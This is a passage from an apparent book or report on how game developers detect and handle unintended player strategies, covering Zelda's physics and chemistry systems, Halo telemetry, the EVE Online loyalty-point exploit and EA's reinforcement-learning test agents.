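This formalizes the reason for the glass barrier in chamber 04. On a 2011 laptop, the program took between 7 seconds and two and a half minutes to produce each example puzzle on a 10-by-10 grid with about 40 pieces. The program's guarantee covers only the concept the designer wrote down, so a puzzle can still contain a shortcut that avoids some other lesson.

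A similar search works on finished games. *The Unexpected Consequence of Incremental Design Changes* (Sturtevant, Decroocq and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that solved 108 of the 129 levels in the puzzle game Snakebird and its sequel within a limit of a million steps. In level 39, players seem meant to put two blocks into two notches before climbing to the exit, as a published walkthrough does, but the program solved the level with one block. The researchers had not spoken to the designers, but thought the designers had probably overlooked this solution, since one more row of blocks at the top would have prevented it.

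Snakebird's creatures move one square at a time, so a program can reproduce the game's rules exactly. Portal's physics is much more complicated, and the model of it used in the complexity proofs leaves out collisions between two moving objects. A search based on that model would miss any shortcut that depended on such a collision.

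## Breath of the Wild and Tears of the Kingdom: testing a world run by physics

Collisions between moving objects are a side issue in Portal, but they happen constantly in The Legend of Zelda: Breath of the Wild. In this 2017 Nintendo game, the player controls Link, who crosses the large open kingdom of Hyrule by climbing, burning, rolling and freezing things. The 2023 sequel, Tears of the Kingdom, also lets players glue objects together to build machines. Valve could review Portal's shortcuts room by room, but Hyrule is too large for that. Nintendo relied more on consistent rules and recorded play, and it left most of the surprises in the game.

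### Multiplying actions and objects

In the conference talk *Change and Constant*, three of the first game's directors described how they broke with the habits of earlier Zelda games (Fujibayashi, Takizawa and Dohta, 2017). One habit was making objects for use in only one puzzle. According to a detailed report of the talk by the games site Thumbsticks, game director Hidemaro Fujibayashi said this let the team polish each puzzle but used up a lot of resources.

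His alternative was "multiplicative gameplay", in which objects react to whatever the player does and to each other, in the same way everywhere in the world. Ten actions and thirty kinds of object, for example, make 300 combinations.

Fujibayashi changed the walls first. Earlier Zelda games used them to keep players on a set path, but in Breath of the Wild Link can climb them and then glide down from the top. The climb that broke the levels of Deus Ex is therefore an ordinary way to travel in Hyrule. It also has a limit that the Deus Ex climb lacked, because Link gets tired. Fujibayashi told The Verge that this limit led to much of the rest of the game (Webster, *A chat with the directors of The Legend of Zelda*, 2017). Players need to plan a route up a mountain or prepare food that keeps Link going, so the designers filled the land with ingredients and animals.

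### The chemistry engine

The general rules resemble the tagged properties in Deus Ex, but technical director Takuhiro Dohta split them between two systems. A physics engine calculates how things move. What Nintendo called a chemistry engine calculates what state they are in, such as burning or frozen. As Thumbsticks reported, the chemistry engine sorts the world into elements, such as fire, water, ice, electricity and wind, and materials, which are solid things such as trees, rocks and Link himself. It then applies three rules:

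- An element can change the state of a material, as when fire burns the leaves off a tree.
- An element can change the state of another element, as when water puts out fire.
- A material cannot change the state of another material.

In an invented example, a wooden crate is holding back a boulder on a slope, and the player drops a lit torch under a tree beside the crate. The fire burns the leaves and spreads to the crate. Without the fire, the tree would not change the crate, since both are materials. Once the crate has burnt away, the physics engine makes the boulder roll down into the enemy camp below. If it rains early enough, the water puts out the fire and the boulder stays where it is.

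Elements can also push things directly. In one of Dohta's examples, Link stands on a raft and swings a large leaf, making a gust of wind that drives the raft forward.

The third rule saves a lot of work. With five elements and forty materials (an invented number), there are 990 different pairs, but the chemistry engine can ignore the 780 that consist of two materials, which leaves 210. Two materials can still collide, but the physics engine handles that.

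Neither engine is realistic. Dohta described "liars physics", meaning physics adjusted to make the game respond well, and said players believe in a game's rules as long as they are consistent and clever. The rules also hold over long distances, so a determined player can roll a rock from the start of the game to where Link fights the final boss.

### A river and some trees

Before building this world, the team tested its rules in a small prototype. It looked like the first Legend of Zelda, a two-dimensional game from the 1980s, but ran on a three-dimensional engine. The prototype contained no puzzles. The designers supplied a river, some trees and a goal, and the player had to find a way to reach the goal. In the example Thumbsticks describes, Link cuts down a tree and uses the trunk to cross the river.

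A prototype like this tests whether the rules are worth having. If players could do nothing interesting with a river and some trees, adding more of them would not have helped, and the team would have found this out before artists drew the full world. The prototype could not show whether players would enjoy finding their way around a huge landscape, and that turned out to be a problem.

The rules also made puzzles easier to produce. The finished game has more than 100 shrines, small separate areas that mostly contain puzzles. Fujibayashi told Webster that the team mass-produced them from the physics and chemistry rules already in the game, and that this took fewer resources than people would think.

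### Where the testers went

Nintendo first tried to guide players with about fifteen towers that were tall enough to see from far away and revealed part of the map when climbed. The designers placed characters, enemy camps and other events along the routes between them. The team explained what went wrong in a 2017 lecture at CEDEC, a Japanese developers' conference. GMTK's *How Nintendo Solved Zelda's Open World Problem* reconstructs the lecture from Japanese reports.

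Nintendo recorded where testers went and plotted their routes on a heat map. About 80% followed the main route from tower to tower. The other 20% wandered more or less at random, often without finding much. Nintendo wanted neither result. Many testers also complained that the game was pulling them along as if by an invisible rope.

The complaints matter as much as the heat map, which shows where people walked but not whether they minded. The 80% of players who took one road might have liked it. Mike Ambinder of Valve preferred watching players to asking them, but here the designers needed to do both.

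The designers therefore spread the attractions around. The Famicast's *Part 1* (2017), an English summary of the lecture, calls the new idea "gravity", meaning that structures of differing visibility and importance pull players off their route in different directions. The strength of the pull depends on the player. Someone who likes fighting, for example, will go after enemy camps to get better weapons. Nintendo also gave players more reasons to visit the smaller places. Stables, which had been only for registering horses, got beds, a shop and characters with rumours. The designers also made money scarce so that players would mine ore in the mountains.

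With so many attractions, a player on open ground might have seen dozens at once. The team therefore shaped much of the land according to what it called the triangle rule. A hill or mountain that narrows towards the top hides whatever is behind it, then reveals it gradually as the player climbs or walks round. It also lets the player choose whether to go over or round. The largest triangles served as landmarks, medium ones blocked the view, and small ones varied the rhythm of play. Designers used a rectangular shape to hide something completely until the player had passed the shape. In one example from the lecture, a hill hides a bridge-like structure, which hides a tower.

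A second heat map showed that routes were much more evenly spread. According to GMTK, the 80/20 split had disappeared, and almost all players still reached the key locations eventually. This is good evidence that the new design worked, but not that the triangles were the reason. Cryer's *Zelda: Breath of the Wild's first playtests failed miserably* credits the terrain alone. According to GMTK's fuller account, Nintendo also changed the landmarks and rewards, so comparing the two maps can't separate the effects of these changes.

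### Deaths worth keeping

In a podcast interview transcribed by the fan site Zelda Dungeon, Fujibayashi says that besides routes, the recording tool showed each tester's name, remaining health and number of deaths on a single screen. Testers started in a cluster on the high plateau where the game begins and then dispersed, some along routes the team had not expected. Nintendo later turned the tool into a player feature called Hero's Path, which was part of the first paid expansion and draws the player's own route on the map.

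The team saw some clusters of deaths as useful. Many testers fell off the towers and died. Fujibayashi told Webster that the designers changed the bases of the towers to make them a little easier, but chose not to prevent falls entirely, because falling taught people to be careful before they went out into the rest of the world. Art director Satoru Takizawa added, "They fall, they learn." A designer who had only a count of deaths could easily have put a railing round each tower and removed that lesson.

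### Signposts for bugs

The game's first test play produced 617 freezes in two days, according to The Famicast's *Part 4* (2017), which summarises another CEDEC session. Some team members thought any time available for debugging would be better spent adding features. But the team decided to fix bugs from the start, and built the tools for this into its own editor.

Developers could put up a sign in the game world wherever something needed work. As Kotaku Australia's *Breath Of The Wild's Biggest Design Secret* (2017) describes, clicking on a bug's sign opened its database entry, where testers and programmers could compare notes. A report made from within the game also recorded the player's coordinates and details of the current scene and events, so whoever found the bug could tell which colleague to send it to. These details are especially useful in a systemic game, because a bug may depend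 on what is nearby, and a written description such as "the crate vanished near the river" leaves most of that out.

Programmers also placed some 6,000 checks throughout the game to make problems more noticeable, using a function called ZELDA_ERROR that they had created to prevent freezes. Other programs moved Link through parts of the world automatically, and Dohta told Webster that he would suddenly get a flood of emails when they hit a bug. Staff still had to check some things by eye, such as how objects burned and whether weapons floated properly. Automatic runs can detect when the game stops, but it keeps running if a wooden shield sinks when it should float.

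### Three hundred people stop work

The developers also regularly played the game from start to finish. GamesRadar+'s *Zelda: Breath of the Wild devs explain the surprising process* (2017) reports that near the end of development, about 300 people spent roughly a week doing nothing but playing. Producer Eiji Aonuma, who was responsible for the schedule, worried at first that there wouldn't be time to finish the game. He changed his mind when he saw that playing raised the staff's motivation.

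At forty hours each, 300 people would play for 12,000 hours. If each person's week counts as five separate sessions, there would be 1,500 sessions, and a trick that appears in one session in 1,000 would still have a 22% chance of not appearing in any of them. The true chance was probably higher, since colleagues' sessions are not independent.

Fujibayashi thought the week helped more by getting staff to see how their work fitted with their colleagues' and consider how to improve both than by finding faults. He said people misunderstand the story when they assume the big improvements came from the data. In a game where every object can affect every other, someone who makes trees needs to know what the people who make fire are doing. But this is the director's own impression, and Nintendo had no similar team that skipped the week to compare with.

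### Objects with infinite mass

Tears of the Kingdom grew out of experiments with parts from Breath of the Wild. In Nintendo's team interview *Ask the Developer, The Legend of Zelda* (2023), Fujibayashi recalls attaching four rotating cogwheels to a board to make a car, then adding a cannon to make a tank. He proposed letting Link stick things together in the same way, and this ability became Ultrahand. Lead physics programmer Takahiro Takayama thought the prototype would make a great game and that "development is going to be chaos".

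Much of the chaos came from objects that did not follow the physics. Early in development, many gates and gears were kinematic rigid bodies, which the game moved at a speed taken from a hand-made animation, regardless of what was in the way. They were easy to build, but they had "infinite mass" (Bryant Francis, *How Nintendo did the impossible with Tears of the Kingdom's physics system*, 2024).

In a collision, each object receives a push, or impulse, *J*, and its velocity changes by

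Δ*v* = *J* / *m*

where *m* is its mass. An impulse of 20 newton-seconds changes the speed of a 10-kilogram crate by 2 metres per second and that of a one-tonne gate by 2 centimetres per second. As the mass grows towards infinity, the change shrinks to nothing. No crate, however heavy or strong, can slow a kinematic gate.

This causes no trouble if the crate can move out of the way. But if the player puts it under the gate, the animation moves the gate down until the two overlap, and the physics engine pushes the crate down to separate them. The floor can't move either, so the engine pushes the crate back up into the gate. No position keeps the crate clear of both, and the engine's repeated corrections can squash it or fling it across the room. Eurogamer's *Zelda: Tears of the Kingdom devs explain* (2024) describes a clip the team showed at a conference that year, in which an object caught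 under a gate crumbled until it imploded. Takayama said he kept hearing colleagues shout "It broke!" or "It went flying!"

The solution came from Breath of the Wild, where two cogwheels would not turn together until the team let the physics engine drive them. For the sequel, the team let the physics engine drive everything that could move. The gate now had an ordinary mass, a constraint that let it slide only along its track, and a motor to drive it, so a crate underneath could push back and stop it.

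This complicates Dohta's 2017 remark to Webster that filling the world with rules instead of handmade objects had stabilised it and reduced bugs. The gates show that mixing scripting and physics can be worse than using either alone. In a fully scripted game, nobody could have put a crate under the gate unless the designers had planned for it, and in a fully physical one the crate would have held. The failures happened when scripted objects met physical ones, and Ultrahand let players bring the two together almost anywhere.

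### The propped-open gate and the cooking pot

Making the gates physical changed the puzzles in some shrines. The player was supposed to hold a gate open by putting an object on a switch, but could now wedge the object under the gate instead. Takayama said this was exactly the kind of play that Nintendo wanted, and took it as proof that the team had been right to make everything physical. Valve, by contrast, had put up a glass barrier when Portal's testers ignored the box in chamber 04. That room was meant to teach one lesson, about boxes and buttons. If a shrine is meant to teach anything, it is that Hyrule's rules apply there too, and players can learn that at least as well from the wedge as from the switch.

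Complete physics also required the team to set some weights by hand. The game calculated an object's weight from its shape and material. Wooden boards came out too heavy because artists had made them thicker than real ones so that players could see and handle them. Takayama told Bryant Francis that he picked up real boards of the kind sold in hardware shops to judge how the game's boards should feel.

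Players could put the portable cooking pot down anywhere, but the ground in Hyrule is rarely flat, so the soup would have spilled. According to Eurogamer, the team considered extendable legs to hold the pot upright, but settled on a joint between the base and the bowl that kept the bowl level.

Players soon saw that they could use the pot as a joint, by gluing one part of a machine to its base and another to its bowl so that the two parts could tilt against each other. They used pots as wheel suspension, robot arms and flexible couplings for long vehicles, and some players used them to let lasers swing towards their targets. Takayama said his team was "so happy" about the pots. Similarly, Deus Ex's designers made the proximity mine solid for one purpose, and players used that solidity for another.

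The pots were less disruptive than the mines because players were already meant to build vehicles, and the pots gave those vehicles better suspension. The game also has no separate system for vehicles, only wheels, boards and other parts that follow the general rules, so the designers had no list of approved machines that the pots could undermine.

### Limits that players can see

Nintendo limited how long players' machines can run. Powered parts such as fans draw on a battery, which Nintendo presents as the magical counterpart of the meter that limits Link's climbing. Both limits work even when nobody has foreseen what the player will do. Unlike the Deus Ex mines, which never ran out, a flying machine that no designer imagined still runs out of power.

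Other limits apply to single objects, and the designers made these limits visible. In a later chapter of the same interview, Nintendo's *Ask the Developer Vol. 9, The Legend of Zelda* (2023), Fujibayashi recalls that one place had stacks of crates players couldn't move. The team made them movable because players would have been disappointed. From then on, artists tied ropes round anything fixed or covered it with a cloth, and put a lid on every unbreakable jar.

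Ropes and lids are still special cases, like the height limit that Harvey Smith considered for the mines, but players can learn what a rope means and rely on it for the rest of the game. They don't have to try a crate, fail and wonder which other rules have exceptions.

### Stunts kept and duplicates removed

Nintendo expected players to go beyond its plans. The team let players of Breath of the Wild head for the final castle almost from the beginning, then waited to see whether anyone would manage it. Fujibayashi told Webster that he was looking forward to the speedrunners, who compete to finish games as fast as possible. If they did things the team had not expected, he said, "it's not a bug". Players later rode logs like surfboards and performed other physics stunts. Dohta said in Game Developer's 2024 article on these stunts that they gave the team "confidence to go even further" in the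 sequel. He was also relieved that they hadn't spoiled the game for everyone else.

Updates to Breath of the Wild removed some tricks. ZeldaMods' *Versions*, a history of the game's updates on a site for people who modify it, lists two involving arrows. Players could stand near mounted archers and collect the arrows they shot, for as long as they liked, until an update in April 2017 limited them to the first 20. In August, another update removed a trick that made the game refill supplies of arrows for players who already had plenty. Neither change appeared in the official notes, and those for April listed only "a more pleasant gaming experience".

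In Tears of the Kingdom, players found ways to duplicate items. In one method, outlined by Digital Trends, they attached a material to an arrow and then dropped two identical bows in quick succession. Version 1.1.2 came out on 26 May 2023, two weeks after the game. Its entry in Nintendo's *How to Update The Legend of Zelda: Tears of the Kingdom* lists fixes for excessively loud sound, a quest that players could not finish, and "several issues" with no details. Duplication does not appear there or in the notes for the July and August updates. But players found that their methods no longer worked in the new version, and GamesRadar+'s *Tears of the Kingdom patch removes every known variant* reported that the patch had removed every duplication glitch known at the time. Some players turned off automatic updates so they could keep duplicating items.

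Nintendo gives no reason for these choices in its notes. Perhaps it removed faults in the code and kept whatever followed from the rules, as Fujibayashi's remark about bugs suggests. Duplication fits that explanation, since nothing in Hyrule's physics or chemistry turns one diamond into two. But the explanation doesn't cover the archers, because the rules allowed them to shoot arrows and Link to pick them up, and Nintendo still intervened.

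The arrow tricks and the duplicates both give players an unlimited supply of something they are supposed to go out and find. Nintendo had made money scarce in Breath of the Wild to send players into the mountains, and players with endless supplies have less reason to go. Riding a log down a hillside, by contrast, takes players somewhere new and leaves them with the same number of arrows.

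## Halo 2 and EVE Online: finding unintended strategies in play logs

A player who duplicates diamonds in Tears of the Kingdom ends up with more than they found or bought. Someone watching the screen would notice, but nobody watches millions of players at home. Telemetry covers those players and can show that something odd has happened, though often not why. Microsoft's researchers worked on that problem for the company's Halo series of science-fiction shooters. In EVE Online, a space game run by the Icelandic studio CCP Games, the records contained plenty of evidence of an exploit, but five players still used it for two weeks.

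### Dots on a map

Intelligent Artifice's *Gameplay metrics* (2015) quotes a 1999 account of how Valve made the shooter Half-Life. Once most of the game was playable, the team had it automatically record each player's position, health, weapons and time, along with major actions such as saving the game. The team used these records to fine-tune the game.

By 2008, Microsoft had 20 researchers studying how people played its games, about three on each big title. Koster's notes on a conference talk, *GDC2008* (2008), describe their methods. The researchers first marked each death on a map of a Halo level with a black dot, but there were too many dots to see a pattern. When they used colour to show the density of deaths, the dangerous places stood out.

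Like Nintendo's route maps of Hyrule, these maps let designers compare their plans with what players did. A designer might want players to race through a dangerous passage but find that they crept through it. In multiplayer games, the researchers also sorted deaths by weapon, and designers moved items and changed the terrain in response. A weapon that causes far more deaths than other weapons may give players who use it an advantage nobody planned, or it may just be close to where everyone starts.

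BioWare, which makes role-playing games, logged how players spent their time. Players averaged 114 minutes on one planet in Mass Effect, including 57 walking, 21 in combat and 13 in conversation. Players called an early version of another planet slow, and the log showed a lot of talk and little fighting, so BioWare cut some conversations and added combat. Such measurements were useful because testers' impressions often didn't match them. A good battle or an annoying bug could distort a tester's memory of a whole level, and designers misjudged levels when they had grown fond of a character or some dialogue.

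### Linking the log to the player

Nintendo needed its testers' complaints as well as its route maps. Microsoft's researchers built a system called TRUE (Tracking Real-Time User Experience) to link what players say with what they do, and used it on Halo 2. The game logs events such as deaths, with the time and circumstances. Players answer short questions during play about what they think, and a video records the session. The records are linked by time, so a researcher can go from a death in the log to the video of it and to what the player said soon afterwards.

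In an invented example, 25 testers play a mission with ten fights. They die about twice each in most of the fights, but nine times each in the seventh. The researcher looks up the causes of those deaths and finds that grenades caused most of them. The enemies may throw too many, or players may not realise they should keep moving. The researcher watches the ten seconds before each death and sees that the grenades come from a ledge that players can't see as they enter. In their answers, the testers also describe the fight as unfair. The designers move the enemies off the ledge, and testers in a new group die three times each in that fight.

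If the first group had called it the best fight in the game, the designers might have left it alone, as Nintendo did with the falls from its towers. The same steps can also lead a researcher to an unintended solution. If most testers need six minutes for a fight and one needs twenty seconds, the researcher can watch the faster tester's recording first.

Testers' answers depend on what researchers ask. In Polygon's *The time I tried to ruin Halo 2*, the researcher John Hopson recalls a study of the game's matchmaking, which automatically chose people's opponents. Testers said they hated it, but after release players loved it, and it became the standard for online play. Hopson calls the study the biggest "miss" of his career. He blames it partly on "affective forecasting", meaning that the testers had to guess how they would feel in a situation they had not experienced. Testers have to guess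 much less when they are asked about a fight that ended a few seconds ago.

Microsoft also used surveys to measure what players thought of a game as a whole. *A survey method for assessing perceptions of a game* (Davis, Steury and Pagulayan, 2005) describes a case in which a survey helped designers make a game more fun. But a survey can't reveal a trick unless players who know it mention it.

### What averages hide

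Ambinder, the psychologist at Valve, listed the strengths and weaknesses of play statistics. They are objective, show trends across all players, allow comparisons with a baseline and track changes over time, but they lack context, take rigour to use properly and can lead designers to see patterns that aren't there. His most important warning for anyone hunting exploits is that "averages hide extreme examples".

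Suppose 50,000 players each earn 1,000 points a day, and then five of them find a trick that earns them 100,000. The average rises to about 1,010. A busy weekend could easily change it by more than that, so a designer who watches only the average will probably miss the trick until many more people use it. But if the designer sorts players by earnings, those five will be at the top of the list on the first day.

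A designer looking for exploits should therefore search for individual cases that are hard to explain by ordinary play. Some useful searches, with invented examples, are:

| Search for | Example | Innocent explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers | A player earns 100 times the usual points | The player is very good, or plays all day |
| Impossible speeds | A player covers 900 metres in 10 seconds, but the top speed is 12 metres per second | The player used a teleporter |
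| Sudden wealth | A player has 10 diamonds on Monday and 4,000 on Tuesday | A friend gave them the diamonds |
| Books that don't balance | A player has more diamonds than they found, bought or received | The log missed some events |
| Rare events that become common | Players win a difficult prize every few minutes | The prize is easier than the designers thought |

During a public test of Halo 5's multiplayer mode, players appeared to be winning a rare and difficult medal every few minutes, according to Microsoft's *The high-tech research behind making Halo 5*. The developers spotted this with Trill and Tempe, two tools that analyse large amounts of data as it arrives, and then found the glitch that caused it.

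Comparing players with each other might not have revealed that glitch, because a player who wins a medal every few minutes isn't an outlier if everyone else does too. The developers needed to know how rare the medal was supposed to be. The same problem arises once reinforcement learning has trained an agent to use an exploit in almost every attempt, because the attempts without the exploit are then the outliers.

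Limits based on the rules avoid this problem, but they have to fit the game. A speed limit would be useless in Portal, where players are supposed to cross a room in an instant.

Any of these searches will also flag honest players. Suppose a search covers a million sessions, ten of which contain an exploit. It finds all ten, but also flags one honest session in 1,000. Only 1% of the roughly 1,010 flagged sessions then contain the exploit. That is still far fewer sessions to review than a million, but someone has to look at the recordings before punishing anyone.

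### A reward for blowing things up

EVE Online's players share one galaxy, where they trade, fight and form large alliances. They buy and sell most things with a currency called ISK. They can also join a faction's militia and fight its enemies. In 2012, an expansion called Inferno began rewarding them with loyalty points for killing enemy players. They could spend these points on goods in a special store, then sell the goods for ISK.

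Points for a kill depended on the value of what it destroyed, including cargo. CCP Games' *The FW Exploit 2012* (2012) explains that the game valued each item at its average purchase price over a certain number of days. Aryth, who led the "economic warfare cabal" of Goonswarm, a large alliance, gives the account of the players who exploited this in the forum post *Goons 4x4ing through the Sandbox* (2012).

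CCP awarded one point for every 10,000 ISK of destroyed value. Aryth says a point could be turned into goods worth about 2,000 ISK. The rate looked safe because players who destroyed their own property would lose about 8,000 ISK per point if the system valued that property at its true price. CCP had published the formula before release, and Aryth's group built a spreadsheet to check each part of the new system for weaknesses.

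The group's first method used datacores, items that its members could buy in the loyalty store for 25 points and 25,000 ISK each. They put the datacores in a cargo ship and destroyed it with a character they had enlisted on the other side. The game valued a datacore at 317,000 ISK, which should have earned about 32 points. It earned 63.5, because a bug also gave points for cargo that survived the explosion, and the players could pick up that cargo and blow it up again. If half the cargo survives each time, the game counts each item

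1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2

times on average, which fits Aryth's figure. Each datacore therefore brought in 38.5 more points than it cost. At 2,000 ISK each, those were worth 77,000 ISK, three times the 25,000 ISK that the player had paid.

CCP soon fixed the bug, and surviving cargo no longer earned points. A datacore then earned its owner only about 7 points, worth less than 14,000 ISK, and the method lost money. But the fix did not change how CCP calculated prices, and the group turned to that next.

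### The price of a worthless item

One member guessed that CCP used a three-month, game-wide average price. To check, the group picked an item that sold only five to ten times in 90 days and repeatedly bought it from themselves at absurd prices. When CCP next updated its prices, the item's price reached a record high. The group then did the same with an unused item from the loyalty store.

A small example shows why this worked. The prices and quantities are invented, but the values of points are those that Aryth gives. Suppose an item normally costs 1,000 ISK and has sold nine times in the past three months. A player puts one up for sale at a million ISK and buys it with a second character. The money goes from one of the player's pockets to the other, apart from any fees, but the average price rises to

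(9 × 1,000 + 1,000,000) ÷ 10 = 100,900 ISK.

The player now buys 1,000 of these items from a store at the usual price of 1,000 ISK, loads them into a ship and destroys it with the second character.

| | Normal average price | Manipulated average price |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 1,000 items | 1 million ISK | 1 million ISK |
| Value according to the game | 1 million ISK | 100.9 million ISK |
| Loyalty points earned | 100 | 10,090 |
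| Value of those points | 200,000 ISK | 20.18 million ISK |
| Result | Loses 800,000 ISK | Gains 19.18 million ISK |

The player needs a supply outside the market. If they bought the 1,000 items from other players at 1,000 ISK, those purchases would also count towards the average and eventually pull it down to about 2,000 ISK. Aryth's group avoided this problem by using the loyalty store, which sold goods at fixed prices. Unpopular items worked best, since a few fake sales could outweigh all the real ones. Kotaku Australia quotes an account of the exploit in which a single sale for a billion ISK raises an almost worthless item's average to about half a billion.

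In general, if an item really costs *c* and the game values it at *a*, a point costs the player

10,000 × *c* / *a*

With points worth 2,000 ISK, the trick becomes profitable once the game's price for the goods is more than five times the real one. Aryth says the group eventually got points for 81 ISK each, which implies that the game's price was more than 120 times the real one.

The group also used its profits to lower the prices it paid in the store. Players could donate loyalty points to their faction, and a faction with a high enough rank got a 50% discount. The group repeatedly donated enough points to restore its faction to that rank. Other members of the militia thought their own efforts were winning the war.

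Playtests with newcomers would be very unlikely to find this, since few newcomers enlist two characters on opposite sides, study price updates for weeks and blow up their own ships. Aryth says even the group couldn't test much of its theory on CCP's public test server, so they waited for the release.

### How CCP found out

The five players told CCP about the exploit themselves, after using it for about two weeks. According to the group's account, which Aryth published on 21 June 2012, CCP already knew about the trick and had patched it. The same day, CCP Navigator (2012) announced in *Recent exploit discovered with Factional Warfare Loyalty Points* that CCP had adjusted some average prices and opened an investigation. The notice pointed to a forum thread where the manipulation had "come to light".

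CCP later published a chart of the loyalty points that players had earned that year, which showed a huge spike lasting about two weeks. The five players had earned so much that the exploit was visible even in this simple total. CCP doesn't say whether anyone noticed the spike before the players came forward.

An accounting check would have found nothing wrong, since the game had issued every point for a recorded kill. Searches for unusual activity had a better chance of finding the exploit. A few characters kept killing each other's cargo ships, which were full of an item that hardly anyone used. The price of a nearly worthless item had reached a record high, and the faction's standing sometimes jumped by 50 to 70 points in an hour. The players joked about keeping each character below two billion loyalty points, because they feared that the game couldn't store a number above 2,147,483,647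 and that a larger total would turn negative. Balances that large would have shown up in a search for sudden wealth even with a roughly chosen threshold.

Logs are also useful after someone reports an exploit. CCP Lilith (2009) writes in *War makes thieves and peace hangs them* that a relatively small number of players had used an earlier starbase exploit "on an industrial scale". CCP Games' *Update regarding the Starbase exploit* reports that the company restored old databases and found that the same players had been using the bug since at least January of that year, at first on a smaller scale. The company was still working to restore data from 2006. A studio that deletes its logs after a month can't trace an exploit back this far, and may never learn how much players earned from it.

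### Clever trading or an exploit?

CCP had a harder decision than Nintendo did with duplicated diamonds. Engadget's *CCP addresses EVE faction warfare exploit, players punished* (2012) points out that EVE had always allowed market manipulation. The players had bought overpriced goods, shot down ships and spent their rewards, all of which the game permitted.

CCP Games admitted that the edge of acceptable play is "REALLY hard to see at times", but ruled that the players had crossed it. It objected that five people had overwhelmed a feature made for everyone. It also said this counted as an exploit because the system let them "print" loyalty points, even though they had to put in some ISK.

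The argument about printing is the stronger one. If 5,000 players had used the trick, it would have been more widely shared but would have done more damage. The five players got as many points as they liked from the game itself, and no rival could outbid them. A trader who corners the market in a mineral, by contrast, makes money at the expense of other traders, who can respond by selling their own stocks or finding another supplier. This distinction resembles the one Nintendo seems to have made between log-surfing and endless arrows.

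The scheme still hurt other players. The group sold so many goods from the store that prices collapsed, and Aryth boasted that traders had taken massive losses. Players who had earned their loyalty points honestly, by completing missions, also got less valuable goods for them.

### What CCP took back

The investigators temporarily seized all of the five players' loyalty points and goods from the store. They planned to remove each player's gains and return the ISK that the player had originally put in. CCP let the five keep their accounts in good standing because they had reported the exploit, whereas it had banned players over the starbase bug. In its ruling, CCP did not mention compensation for the traders who lost money.

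Press reports put the profits in the trillions of ISK, and Engadget valued them at $175,000. CCP told Prima Games that it had not verified the players' total of 5 trillion ISK, but called the scheme "an illegal enterprise from our perspective".

CCP also gave its usual reward to the person who reported the exploit. It said that players should report a problem before using it, and that two weeks of "testing" should not bring anyone a tremendous benefit. It called its treatment of the five lenient and told other players to take the case as a warning.

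If players who confess lose only their profits, this leniency lets them use an exploit first and report it later with little risk. They also keep everything if they never report it and nobody notices. But a studio that bans everyone who confesses will get fewer reports. CCP needed those reports because its first fix had removed the bug that doubled rewards without closing the larger hole.

CCP first corrected some average prices by hand. It then changed the system to prevent a gap between an item's average price and its actual cost. It said it would keep monitoring the results, but it didn't publish the new method. Using the median, or middle, price would have kept the single fake sale in the invented example from distorting the result, because nine of the ten sales were genuine, but it would not have stopped Aryth's group, who could make most of the sales of an unpopular item themselves.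 If CCP's change does keep the two prices equal, each point again costs a player 10,000 ISK, and players lose money by blowing up their own ships.

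## EA's testing agents: using reinforcement learning to search for exploits

Aryth's group found the flaw in EVE Online's prices because its members were looking for profit. Electronic Arts (EA), which publishes the Battlefield shooters and several series of sports games, has trained agents to look for exploits in its own games before players find them. It uses reinforcement learning, rewarding the agents for things like reaching a place or scoring a goal.

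### Gaps in walls and rarely visited places

EA already tested its games with scripted bots. Such bots usually follow a navigation mesh, a map of walkable surfaces that developers prepare. Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that bots that keep to the mesh will miss many faults, because players can go anywhere the game's physics allows.

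The researchers' own agents used gamepad controls instead of a navigation mesh. They earned reward for moving towards a goal and lost as much for moving away. In one test level, the researchers had removed a wall's collision mesh, the invisible shape that makes an object solid. The scripted bot went round the wall as usual, but the trained agents learned to walk through it. Another level had five spots where a character would get stuck, and the researchers could find all five from the places where agents ran out of time.

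These agents had no information about how people were meant to play the game. The researchers consider that useful for finding exploits, and it might have helped reveal that players could climb walls using mines in Deus Ex.

The agents also performed about as many actions per second as 3,000 people. But an agent rewarded for reaching goals stops exploring once it has a quick route. Early in training the agents spread out over the whole level, and by the end nearly all of them took the same path.

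Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore rewarded agents for going where few had been before. Their program recorded points at least 5 metres apart on a map 500 metres square, counted the visits *N* to each point, and paid

reward = 0.5 × (1 − *N* / 500)

Agents received a reward of almost 0.5 for reaching a new place, 0.25 for a place with 250 visits, and nothing for a place with 500. With this reward, 320 agents took about 24 hours to cover 90% of the map, which included difficult jumps, climbable walls and lifts. Agents that moved at random reached only the easy parts.

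Designers could also draw a boundary, and the program saved the paths of agents that crossed it. Some agents escaped through a gap the researchers had planted, but others found unintended faults. In one place, agents got stuck between two objects until the physics engine threw them into the sky, much as a gate could fling a crate across the room in early versions of Tears of the Kingdom. In another, they climbed a corner where the walls sloped and reached a platform without taking the lift.

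### Unstable builds and sceptical developers

The researchers had made these levels themselves. Commercial games caused more trouble, as Gillberg, Bergdahl and colleagues (2023) report in *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing in AAA Games*. Testing Battlefield V's 601 features by hand would have taken about 300 work-years, so EA had good reason to try using agents. In Battlefield 2042, agents learned to fly helicopters that, early in development, even expert players could hardly steer. In Dead Space, they learned to move without gravity.

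Reinforcement learning needs a great many attempts, so it helps to run many agents at once. The team ran 250 in Battlefield 2042, where many players can share one copy of the game, but only 7 in the single-player Dead Space. Speeding up the game would also have produced attempts faster, but at higher speed the physics failed and parked helicopters fell through the ground. An agent trained that way might have learned to exploit faults that players would never encounter.

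The games also kept changing, so the team advises others to start from the most stable version they have, ignore updates until training works, and expect to retrain later. Most game developers lack the expertise to write good reward functions. Gillberg and colleagues therefore recommend keeping scripted bots and using reinforcement learning only where the bots don't work.

Developers outside EA had doubts too. For *Towards Automated Video Game Testing* (2022), Politowski, Guéhéneuc and Petrillo asked 12 of them about seven testing methods from research. Eight said they would like to use EA's curiosity-driven agents, the most popular method, but only four thought they could fit them into their work. Respondents worried about the cost of engineers, who are paid more than human testers. One said "You don't want to find the bugs you already know about", objecting to a different method that its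 inventors had tried out on planted bugs.

Twelve answers are weak evidence about a whole industry, and Politowski and colleagues call the survey a pilot. But the remark about known bugs is a fair challenge to any automatic tester. EA's explorers had already partly met it by finding the climbable corner.

### One forward against the goalie

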